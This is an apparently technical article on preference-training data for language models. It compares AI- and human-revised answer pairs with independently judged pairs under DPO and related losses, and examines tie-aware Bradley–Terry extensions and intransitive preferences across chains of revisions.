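| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
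| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, but both concentrate on safety, while the test covers general requests. UltraFeedback did best. It has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and none of them consists of revision pairs. In tests with artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

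D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use SHP as their example of pairs with poor contrast. Each pair consists of two responses to the same Reddit post, and the responses may have little in common. This probably helps explain SHP's high connectivity, since unrelated answers differ in many ways and so provide evidence about many features. Revision pairs should have better contrast but lower connectivity.

### Four datasets from the same prompts

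The most direct test of revisions against judgements is a 2024 experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four sets of pairs:

- **Revisions.** Llama wrote an answer and GPT-4 Turbo revised it. They call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR.
- **Llama's answers, judged.** Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better one.
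- **Other models' answers, judged.** The pairs came from UltraFeedback with their existing labels. Models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen answers.
- **Fresh GPT-4 answers.** GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer without editing Llama's, and the label always favoured GPT-4.

They trained Llama on each set with five losses: fine-tuning on the chosen texts, DPO, the two anchored losses (APO-zero and APO-down), and a paired version of KTO, which pushes the chosen text's score above the model's overall drift from its reference. The table shows the gain on MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints. The first number in each cell is for the June 2024 edition, on which Llama scored 41.45% before this training, and the second is for the August edition, on which it scored 40.5%.

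| Loss | Revisions | Llama's answers, judged | Other models' answers, judged | Fresh GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| Paired KTO | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
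| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

Revisions with APO-zero gave the best result on both editions. But with plain DPO, the usual loss, judged pairs of Llama's own answers beat revisions by 3.45 points in June and 0.15 in August.

The choice of loss matters less for judged pairs because the chosen answer is only slightly better than what Llama usually writes, so raising or lowering its probability makes little difference.

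These scores are less precise than they look, because each combination had only one training run and picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score favours runs that fluctuate. Averaging over all the checkpoints avoids the selection problem, and revisions with APO-zero still lead. Their gains averaged 2.93 points on the June edition and 4.39 on the August edition, compared with at most 1.60 and 3.52 for any judged combination. The June results for fine-tuning on revisions and for fine-tuning on Llama's judged answers are identical, including the average and standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.

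AlpacaEval, on which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, gave a different ranking. These are the changes in the length-adjusted win rate, in percentage points:

| Loss | Revisions | Llama's answers, judged | Other models' answers, judged | Fresh GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.65 | 4.98 | 2.94 | −2.89 |
| Paired KTO | 4.33 | 3.02 | −5.69 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.47 | 1.34 | −22.29 | 6.99 |
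| APO-zero | 5.08 | 5.51 | −2.42 | 0.89 |
| APO-down | −6.30 | 7.63 | 2.40 | 1.87 |

On AlpacaEval, judged pairs gave the best result, and revisions came third even with their best loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more, because its questions have known answers and they could run it on every checkpoint. They tested only two checkpoints per run on AlpacaEval, chosen by their MixEval-Hard scores. But a benchmark of questions with known answers may favour a dataset in which a stronger model corrected a weaker one's mistakes. For open-ended writing, the AlpacaEval result is more relevant, and it gives no reason to prefer revisions.

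### Was it the revising or the reviser?

GPT-4 Turbo only picked the winner in the judged pairs, but it wrote the winning text in the revision pairs. Llama might therefore have gained from training on a stronger model's writing, whether or not that writing was a revision.

The set with fresh GPT-4 answers tests this, because its chosen texts also come from GPT-4 but are not revisions of Llama's drafts. Training on this set with DPO or APO-zero lowered the score on both editions of MixEval-Hard. Fine-tuning on the same GPT-4 answers worked well, and better than fine-tuning on the revisions, so the damage evidently came from contrasting them with Llama's answers. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts moved similarly during training on the revisions and on the fresh answers, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed that one model was improving and the other was getting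 worse.

This is good evidence that a stronger writer isn't enough to explain the result. It doesn't show that a weaker reviser would do as well, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues never had Llama, or a model of similar strength, revise the drafts. Nor does it show that closeness helped. Fresh GPT-4 answers probably have more of GPT-4's style than its revisions do, so a model trained on them with the fixed label may simply have learned more of that style.

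The revisions weren't very minimal, either. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a draft or its revision appeared in both. The figure was 39% for two separate Llama answers and 24% for a Llama answer and a fresh GPT-4 answer. In the printed example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. The draft says at one point that two of the five are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also makes two changes that look like matters of taste, adding a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and removing a question to the user at the end.

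Jiang and colleagues tested closeness differently, using the pairs described earlier, in which GPT-4 rewrote the losing answer with the winner as a guide. This combines the two sources of data, because an independent comparison or a known correct answer determines what counts as better, and the revision makes that improvement while staying close to the losing answer.

Plain DPO gave better results on most tests with the rewritten pairs than with the originals. Average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.4% on question answering and from 48.3% to 49.1% on maths. For Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 16.0% to 20.6%, but the unadjusted score fell from 14.8% to 14.4% and the Arena Hard score from 17.6% to 16.8%. The model trained on rewritten pairs gave AlpacaEval answers that were about a quarter shorter and nearly as good, which explains much of its gain in the length-adjusted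 score. For a Mistral model, all three scores rose.

Some of the gain again comes from GPT-4's writing. Jiang and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which GPT-4 made the winner worse and the original winner stayed as the chosen text. The pairs are then close, but GPT-4 has written only the rejected side. They ran these tests with their token-weighted loss:

| Training pairs | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval |
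|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Winner made worse, with the loser as a guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Loser improved, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Loser improved, with the winner as a guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

Pairs made by worsening the winning text gave most of the gain on question answering, about a quarter on AlpacaEval, and none on maths. Closeness between the two texts therefore seems to help on some tasks, while better winning texts seem to explain much of the gain in open-ended writing. Jiang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models are bad at imitating real mistakes, so the worsened texts make poor examples.

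Without the guide, the rewriter has to find the faults itself, as in an ordinary revision, and the AlpacaEval score drops by 2.6 points. Someone who already has judged pairs can use them to tell the rewriter what to fix.

A developer can also mix the two kinds of data. When Jiang and colleagues replaced different shares of the original pairs with rewritten ones, the largest gains came from replacing the first 20%, and replacing more than 80% added little. They didn't measure connectivity, but a mixture would keep some comparisons between unrelated answers.

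SPaR, a 2024 method, relies even less on a stronger writer. A model searches a tree of possible rewrites of its own failed answer until it finds one that follows the instruction, while trying to change nothing else. After three rounds, a Llama 3 8B model scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Pairs with minimal differences suit this task unusually well because an answer either keeps to the limit or doesn't.

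### Closeness is worth little without a quality gap

Huang and Goyal propose a formula for choosing pairs that are close and also differ in quality. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

The margin $r_\Delta$ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two texts. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token changes needed to turn one text into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Two pairs that each have a reward margin of 1 have the same numerator, 0.23. If one has an edit distance of 20 and a log-probability gap of 4, its DCRM is 0.0092, while a pair with an edit distance of 400 and a gap of 99 has a DCRM of 0.0005. If the reward model gives both texts the same score, the DCRM is zero, however similar the texts are.

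Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59) somewhat more strongly than the reward margin alone (0.43), the edit distance (−0.51) or the log-probability gap (−0.55) did.

Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select data, picking the pair with the highest value from five answers to each prompt. The usual method pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst. Llama 2 7B scored 22.4% on AlpacaEval with both methods, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 24.8% with DCRM and 22.8% with the usual method. When they dropped the reward margin from the formula and picked the most similar pairs, Llama 2 scored only 14.8%, not far above its 12.6% before training.

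None of these pairs were revisions, and even the selected ones differed by more than 300 tokens on average. Still, the Llama 2 result suggests that light edits can make poor training pairs. An editor who swaps one acceptable word for another produces a very close pair with nothing useful in it. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they made pairs share text without a targeted correction. They had the model complete the beginning of the winning answer and used the result as the loser. DPO on these pairs did slightly worse than on the originals, at 60.9% against 61.3% on question answering and 15.2% against 16.0% on AlpacaEval.

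### How good the chosen text has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that the contrast hardly matters, because the quality of the chosen text largely determines how well DPO works and the rejected text has much less influence. Their theory uses the formula for the ideal DPO model given earlier and assumes that the two texts are drawn independently.

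To test it, they collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers. With UltraFeedback prompts, when the best answer was always chosen, the AlpacaEval score ranged only from 33.6% with the second-best answer rejected to 36.5% with the worst rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the score rose from 25.8% with the second-worst answer chosen to 36.5% with the best chosen.

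Another test separately varied the quality of the chosen texts and the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected texts. Improving the chosen texts while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the same chosen texts and widening the gap with different rejected texts added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

In revision pairs, a large improvement to a bad draft may therefore be worth less than a small improvement to a good one. Independent sampling has an advantage because a developer can generate many answers and keep the best, while a reviser who stays close to the draft keeps its structure and many of its weaknesses.

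But the claim can't be right for every dataset. In the experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, imitating fresh GPT-4 answers worked better than imitating revisions, yet DPO on the fresh answers lowered the June score by 5 points, while DPO on the revisions raised it by 0.55. A likely reason is that the label in the fresh-answer set always identified the author. Pan and colleagues chose winners by score from a pool of answers, so authorship probably predicted the label less reliably. The rejected text may matter little when the label depends on quality, but a great deal when it depends on the source. The label on a revision pair always depends on the source, so the rejected draft is needed to cancel out everything about the reviser's text that isn't an improvement.

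Pan and colleagues also found a benefit from using rejected texts written by the model being trained. Mixing in 10% of such data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen texts were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Revisions of the model's own drafts automatically provide such rejected texts, unlike old post-edits of another system's output.

All these results come from small models and may not carry over to others. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 pairs helped two models by checking whether training on the pair pushed the model in the same direction as a set of validation pairs. The paper concluded that a pair can help one model and harm another. Selecting 50% to 64% of the pairs separately for each model raised win rates by an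 average of 13.6 percentage points over training on all of them. The ranking of revision pairs and judged pairs on Llama 3 8B is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on a current model, particularly one that already writes better than GPT-4 Turbo did.

### Human judges and human editors

Independent judgements also contain errors, so they are an imperfect standard for checking revision labels. Under Thurstone's formula, a judge whose impressions of two texts are uncorrelated picks the worse text 36% of the time when the quality gap is 0.5. The labellers who ranked answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and labellers in a second group agreed about 77% of the time.

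Agreement of 73% can be turned into a rough error rate. Assume that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73, \qquad a \approx 0.84.$$

About one label in six would then be wrong, and a majority vote of three such labellers would be right about 93% of the time. The figures for human revisions are similar: judges found 83% of the students' edits and 93% of the Kialo edits to be improvements. This suggests that a careful editor's label can be as reliable as a single labeller's vote, and that a careless editor's may be less so. But the texts and judges were completely different, so the comparison doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate.

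Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. Cattelan analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between Milan and St. Gallen, 135 chose Milan, 140 chose St. Gallen and 28 had no preference. Students who spoke Italian were more likely to choose Milan. A model can learn from votes like these that opinion is divided and, with information about the voters, why, but a revision pair records neither the division nor the reasons for it.

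Very few studies directly compare human revisions with human judgements. Berger et al., for example, compared several ways of training on the same post-edits, but had no judged translations of the same sentences to compare them with. D'Oosterlinck et al. and Jiang et al. used AI rather than human revisers.

The closest human comparison is RLHF-V, a 2023 project on models that describe images. Annotators corrected the parts of a description that didn't match the picture, and training on about 1,400 of these corrections cut the model's rate of invented details by 34.8%. The model then made fewer such errors than LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on about 10,000 human comparisons. RLHF-V needed far fewer labels, but the two projects started from different models and trained them differently. RLHF-V used a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words, while LLaVA-RLHF used a separate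 reward model and reinforcement learning. Invented details are also easy to correct, because an annotator can see the picture and delete whatever isn't in it.

A fair test would give the same drafts to two groups of equally skilled people for the same number of hours. One group would edit the drafts, and the other would compare them with separately written answers. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each group's pairs, using the loss that best suits those pairs, and have new judges compare the two models' answers blind. An edit usually takes longer than a comparison, so matching the number of pairs instead of the hours would favour the editors.

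## Ties between draft and revision

A revision pair always has a winner, even when the two texts are equally good, whereas a judge comparing two answers can call a tie if the form allows it. The texts may be equally good because the editor left the draft untouched or made a change of no value, such as replacing "big" with "large". A revision can also improve one quality as much as it worsens another, for example by adding a warning and cutting a useful detail.

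| What the editor did | What the revision label implies | What a tie label would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Left the draft alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Changed "big" to "large" | "Large" is the better word | Either word will do |
| Added a warning, cut a detail | The warning is worth more than the detail | They are worth the same |

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a tie can teach a model more than a win because an equation is a tighter constraint than an inequality. Suppose that a text's score is a weighted sum of its qualities, and an edit adds 2 units of safety and removes 1 unit of helpfulness. A win for the revision shows only that helpfulness has less than twice the weight of safety, while a tie shows that it has exactly twice the weight.

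### What DPO does in each case

An untouched draft contributes no gradient under DPO, just as under IPO, because the two texts in the pair are identical and their margin is always zero. But the loss on such a pair stays at $\log 2$, which distorts the figures that developers watch during training. In the post-edits that Berger and colleagues used, 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian drafts were untouched. With plain DPO on the Russian data, the average loss could never fall below 0.39, however well the model learned the other pairs, and the chosen text could never score strictly higher in more than 43.3% of pairs.

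DPO treats a trivial edit as a full win for the revision. At the start of training, it pushes on a pair with strength $\beta/2$ whether the editor corrected a wrong date or swapped two synonyms. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *TODO* that this strength is always positive, so DPO keeps favouring the chosen answer even when the pair is tied. In their example from UltraFeedback, two answers describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both answers 8.5, but the dataset still marks one as chosen. That answer ends with "Confidence: 95%", which a model could learn to add.

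Trivial edits cancel out only if revisers make them equally often in both directions, which a reviser who always prefers "large" does not.

When a revision improves one quality and worsens another, DPO rewards both changes. The revisions in *Constitutional AI* became less harmful and less helpful on average, and pairs like these would teach a model to become less harmful and less helpful too, even if readers judged the draft and revision equally good overall. Judges can also split evenly while holding strong preferences. Half may insist on the version with a warning and half on the version with more detail.

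### What an untouched draft reveals

Someone who leaves a draft alone may approve of it, may see improvements too small to be worth the effort, or may not have read it properly. Suppose that people edit only when the gain they expect is greater than the effort, $c$. Let $d$ be the typical gain, and let the gain vary from draft to draft with the same logistic noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Then

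$$P(\text{edit}) = P(\text{gain} > c) = \sigma(d - c).$$

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* for another purpose, a version of DPO in which the chosen text has to score higher than the rejected text by a set amount. With $d = 1$, people who find editing effortless change 73% of drafts, while people who need a gain of more than 2 to justify the effort change 27%. The second group's edits have a higher average expected gain, 3.2 instead of 1.8, because this group changes only drafts with serious faults.

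Busy users may supply fewer but better labels because they edit only when they expect a large enough improvement. An AI reviser told to revise every draft has no reason to avoid pointless changes, so its pairs probably contain more ties. However, an editor who expects an improvement can be mistaken and make the text worse.

The share of untouched drafts depends only on the difference between $d$ and $c$, which is 2.7 for the German translations and −0.3 for the Russian ones. The Russian drafts may have needed less correction, or the translators may have been less willing to make small changes. Microsoft's own production system translated the Russian texts, which came from Microsoft Office, so it may have suited them unusually well. The automatic scores that Berger and colleagues report don't show which explanation is right. On XCOMET-XXL the Russian drafts scored lower than the German ones,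 at 91.35 against 94.47, but on the smaller XCOMET-XL they scored slightly higher, at 93.07 against 92.78. Scores for different languages also aren't strictly comparable, so they give little reason to assume that translators left drafts untouched because they approved of them.

To measure haste, a developer could plant known errors in some of the drafts that paid editors receive and count how many survive.

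Drafts that the editor read carefully and approved are still worth keeping for supervised fine-tuning, because throwing them away would leave only the cases in which the editor found fault.

### Two models with room for ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties zero probability. Statisticians proposed two well-known extensions that allow ties, and Chen, Yang and colleagues later built both into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Both extensions use the strength of a text, $\lambda = e^r$, where $r$ is its score.

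Rao and Kupper, in 1967, started from the limits of perception. A judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. If $\alpha$ is the smallest difference that the judge can detect and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, then

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2 + \nu\lambda_1)}.$$

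The first expression equals $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha)$, which has the same form as the editing formula, with perception in place of effort.

Davidson, in 1970, started from a rule known as Luce's choice axiom, which says that the ratio of wins to losses should equal the ratio of strengths. He added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which makes ties most common between equals. The result is

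$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\nu = 3$ in the Rao–Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's, so that two equally good texts tie half the time in both. The table shows the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for the stronger text, in percent:

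| Ratio of strengths | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50 / – / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 3 to 1 | 75 / – / 25 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 40 / 46 / 13 |
| 10 to 1 | 91 / – / 9 | 77 / 20 / 3 | 58 / 37 / 6 |
| 100 to 1 | 99 / – / 1 | 97 / 3 / 0.3 | 83 / 17 / 0.8 |

When one text is three times as strong as the other, Davidson's model predicts three wins for every loss, while Rao and Kupper's predicts five. Davidson's model also allows many more ties between very unequal texts.

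The right value of $\nu$ depends on the judges and the question. For the survey of students in Vienna who chose between foreign universities, Cattelan estimates a threshold at which two equally attractive universities would tie about 12% of the time, the highest rate the model allows for any pair. But 22% of the students had no preference between Milan and Barcelona. Cattelan describes models in which the threshold varies with the judge or with the items. For revisions, it could vary with the type of edit, since a judge is more likely to miss a moved comma than a deleted paragraph.

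### Adding ties to DPO

To put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO, Chen and colleagues use one loss for wins and another for ties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log \sigma(m - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-m - \alpha) + \text{constant}.$$

The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero and pulls the margin back toward zero from either side. If a tied pair has a margin of 2, plain DPO pushes the margin further up with a strength of 0.12 (leaving out the factor $\beta$). The Rao–Kupper loss pulls it back with a strength of 0.67, and the Davidson loss with a strength of 0.23.

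Ties can also stop the margins of revision pairs from growing without limit, even if judges never prefer a draft. Suppose blind judges call one type of edit an improvement 70% of the time and a tie the other 30%. Plain DPO on the 70% has no finite best margin. With the ties included, the best margin is about 2.0 under the Rao–Kupper loss and 3.5 under Davidson's. Using the Rao–Kupper loss on wins alone would not help, because the offset $\alpha$ only strengthens the push toward a larger margin.

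Chen and colleagues tested the losses on translation and summarization. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored them against a human reference. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled as the winner. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. As a check, they swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries. After plain DPO, the model's win rate against human-written summaries was 58.6% with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones, so the labels on these pairs made little difference.

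The table shows results for Chinese–English translation. Where several settings of $\beta$ tied for the best score, it shows the one whose model stayed closest to the reference model. Distance is measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a model that still matches the reference.

| Training | BLEURT | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
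| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 |

(The table leaves out a DPO run that scored 67.7 with translations three times as long as the references.)

Adding ties to plain DPO made the translations slightly worse and kept the model closer to the reference model. The tie-aware losses avoided the drop in quality and kept the model even closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues explain the effect on distance with the formula for the ideal DPO model. If two texts each have a 50% chance of winning, the ideal margin is zero, so the model should keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

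The results for summaries were similar but noisier. At a distance of about 10, the win rate was 67.2% with the Davidson loss and 63.7% with DPO on clear pairs. The best win rate at any distance was 71.5% for both, and 68.0% for the Rao–Kupper loss. But with only 256 test summaries, the sampling error is about 5.6 points either way.

Including ties brought no clear benefit in French–English translation. Plain DPO scored 76.5 on BLEURT without ties and 76.4 with them. The Rao–Kupper loss reached 76.6, but its translations were about 20% too long and scored 85.7 on COMET, another automatic measure, compared with 86.5 for DPO. COMET is the better guide here because BLEURT was also used to select the training pairs and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, can give high scores to long, repetitive translations.

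Models trained without ties also showed strong preferences between translations that BLEURT scored almost equally. After DPO on clear pairs alone at $\beta = 0.1$, the margins on held-out tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a margin of 13 means near certainty. Adding ties to the training data cut the standard deviation to 4.8 for plain DPO, 2.0 for the Davidson loss and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper loss.

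Trivial edits would probably harm plain DPO more than these tied pairs did. The tiny differences in BLEURT score between tied outputs probably favoured no particular style, so their effects largely cancelled out and the model stayed near its reference. The label on a trivial edit always favours the reviser's wording, so it moves the model away from the reference.

Guo and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper model with a smaller threshold, and treat UltraFeedback answers with the same quality score as ties. With 30% ties, Llama 3 8B averaged 71.1% on six standard tests after training with this tie-aware loss and 70.5% after plain DPO. The model had scored 71.1% before either kind of training, so the tie-aware loss only avoided a small decline. They also used human votes from a chatbot comparison site. With 17% ties in the training data, a Mistral model predicted the preferred answer 78.5% of the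 time with the tie-aware loss and 76.3% with DPO. Without any ties, DPO was slightly better, at 77.5% against 76.8%.

### Ties with random labels

A developer can also use ties without changing the loss. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) give each tied pair a random winner and train with ordinary DPO. They prove that when a model scores texts by weighted features, any feature more common among chosen texts, such as a reviser's habit, gains weight from the first training step. They also prove that more data of the same kind doesn't prevent this.

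A random label adds nothing to the average difference between chosen and rejected texts, but it still penalizes a model that strongly favours one text, because the loss rises more when the label disagrees than it falls when the label agrees. Training on many randomly labelled pairs therefore shrinks the weight the model gives to whatever distinguishes the two texts.

The LessWrong post summarizing the study describes an experiment in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number nearly always pointed to the better hotel. When the researchers reversed this pattern in the test hotels, the model chose correctly 64% of the time. When 30% of the training pairs were ties between hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, accuracy rose to 87%, and it stayed at 92% on hotels that followed the original pattern.

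*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), shows which ties help most. The gradient from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the model's preference margin between the two answers, so a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent. One of their tests resembles the problem of revisers who add emojis. They inserted emojis into pairs of answers so that the safe answer usually had more, then made ties by pairing safe answers with copies that had the emojis removed. When the emoji pattern was reversed at test time, a model trained with 500 randomly selected ties was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a model trained with the 500 ties that had the largest margins.

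*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the random labels with reversed ones, so the text in the usual winner's style always loses. It weights the ties so that the average difference in style across the dataset is zero. If 80% of pairs are ordinary and 20% are ties, each tie gets four times the weight of an ordinary pair. This removes the average bias at the start of training, but the model can still learn to favor a style that tends to accompany correct facts.

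### Getting tie labels for revisions

The simplest way to get tie labels is to have judges compare the two texts again, blind, and let them answer "no difference". If judges have to choose, a developer can ask twice, swapping the order of the texts, and record a tie when the answers conflict. Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ gives exactly the probabilities of this procedure if the two answers are independent and each favours text 1 with probability $\sigma\big((r_1 - r_2)/2\big)$. Editors could also mark each change as necessary or optional while they work.

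Another way is to create ties that differ in the reviser's habits. RATE's double rewrite, in which a model adds a quality to a text and then removes it, comes close, since the result should differ from the original only in those habits. Someone would still have to check that the remaining differences don't affect quality, since a rewrite that corrects typos is better than the original. Nobody seems to have tried this on revision pairs.

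The LessWrong post warns against forcing a judge to choose between nearly equal texts. Even a slight bias toward an irrelevant feature can determine the choice, and training on the results can then strengthen that feature.

Forced choices also distort the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if judges see a tie but have to pick a winner at random, the Bradley–Terry model underestimates the difference between the texts. Revision pairs err in the other direction. Take the Rao–Kupper example with strengths of 3 to 1, where the true score difference is 1.10:

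| What happens to the ties | Wins to losses | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats them as ties | 50 to 10, plus 40 ties | 1.10 |
| Judges pick winners at random | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| The developer drops them | 50 to 10 | 1.61 |
| The revision wins them all | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |

The last row shows the result if a developer has a judge find the revisions that are worse than their drafts, reverses those labels and leaves the rest alone. The estimated difference is then twice the true one. Dropping the ties is better but still exaggerates the difference. But if Davidson's model is right, dropping them causes no bias, because the remaining wins and losses have the correct ratio.

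Developers who use plain DPO should probably drop trivial edits, since Chen and colleagues got their best plain DPO results without ties. But the remaining pairs don't show which of the reviser's changes made no difference. If a reviser corrects a mistake and adds an emoji in the same edit, nothing in the pair indicates which change made the answer better. A tie between two correct answers, one with an emoji and one without, would show that the emoji made no difference.

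## Chains of revisions and intransitive preferences

Drafts often go through more than one revision. The model in *Constitutional AI* rewrote each answer four times, producing five versions. If each revision is labeled better than the version before it, this gives four labels. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those labels also ranks the other six pairs, and it puts the last version far above the first, though nobody has compared the two. This inference is safe only if preferences are transitive, meaning that when B beats A and C beats B, C also beats A.

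### Three drafts in a circle

Suppose an answer goes through two revisions, and each version has a score from 1 to 3 for three qualities:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second draft | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third draft | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A reader who prefers whichever text is better on more of the qualities will approve of both revisions, because the second draft beats the first on clarity and brevity, and the third beats the second on correctness and brevity. But the first draft beats the third on correctness and clarity, so the same reader would also approve of going back to the first draft.

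What a Bradley–Terry model concludes depends on which comparisons it gets:

| Training data | Second beats first | Third beats second | Third beats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two revision labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two revision labels, softened with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| All three comparisons | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What the reader would choose | Second | Third | First |

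Training approaches the figures in the top row but never reaches them. With all three comparisons, every draft has one win and one loss, so the model does best by giving them equal scores. Equal scores capture none of the reader's three preferences, but they don't rank the third draft above the first.

Adding a few direct comparisons between first and third drafts changes very little. Suppose the same pattern recurs in many chains, and a developer adds this comparison to one chain in ten. The best margin $m$ for each step then satisfies $\sigma(-m) = 0.1\,\sigma(2m)$, which gives $m \approx 2.2$. The model still assigns the third draft about a 99% chance of beating the first, although the first won every direct comparison.

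The preferences form a circle because the reader counts how many qualities improved and ignores how much each one changed. A reader who adds up the scores gives every draft 6, so all three tie. One who counts correctness double gives them 9, 7 and 8, a consistent ranking with the first draft on top. A blind re-comparison would show that, for this reader, the first revision was a mistake. When the reader only counts qualities, every revision passes the blind test, but the final text still loses to the original.

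Labels taken from the order of writing can't show whether readers' preferences are intransitive. If each version's score is its place in the chain, the scores agree with every label, whatever the texts are like. The labels can contradict each other only if a text recurs, for instance when one edit adds a comma and a later one removes it, or when another chain for the same prompt contains the same texts in a different order. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the data look transitive even if the readers' preferences aren't.

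### Small losses that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a sensible rule that produces cycles. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so the employer chooses the more experienced of two candidates if their scores are within 3 points, and the higher scorer otherwise. If three candidates' scores are spaced 3 points apart and the lower scorers have more experience, the employer prefers the lower scorer in each neighbouring pair but prefers the highest scorer of the three to the lowest.

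The same can happen in a chain of revisions. Suppose each revision makes the prose smoother but drops one minor qualification. A reader who cares most about accuracy, but doesn't mind losing a single qualification, would accept each of four such revisions but still prefer the first version to the fifth.

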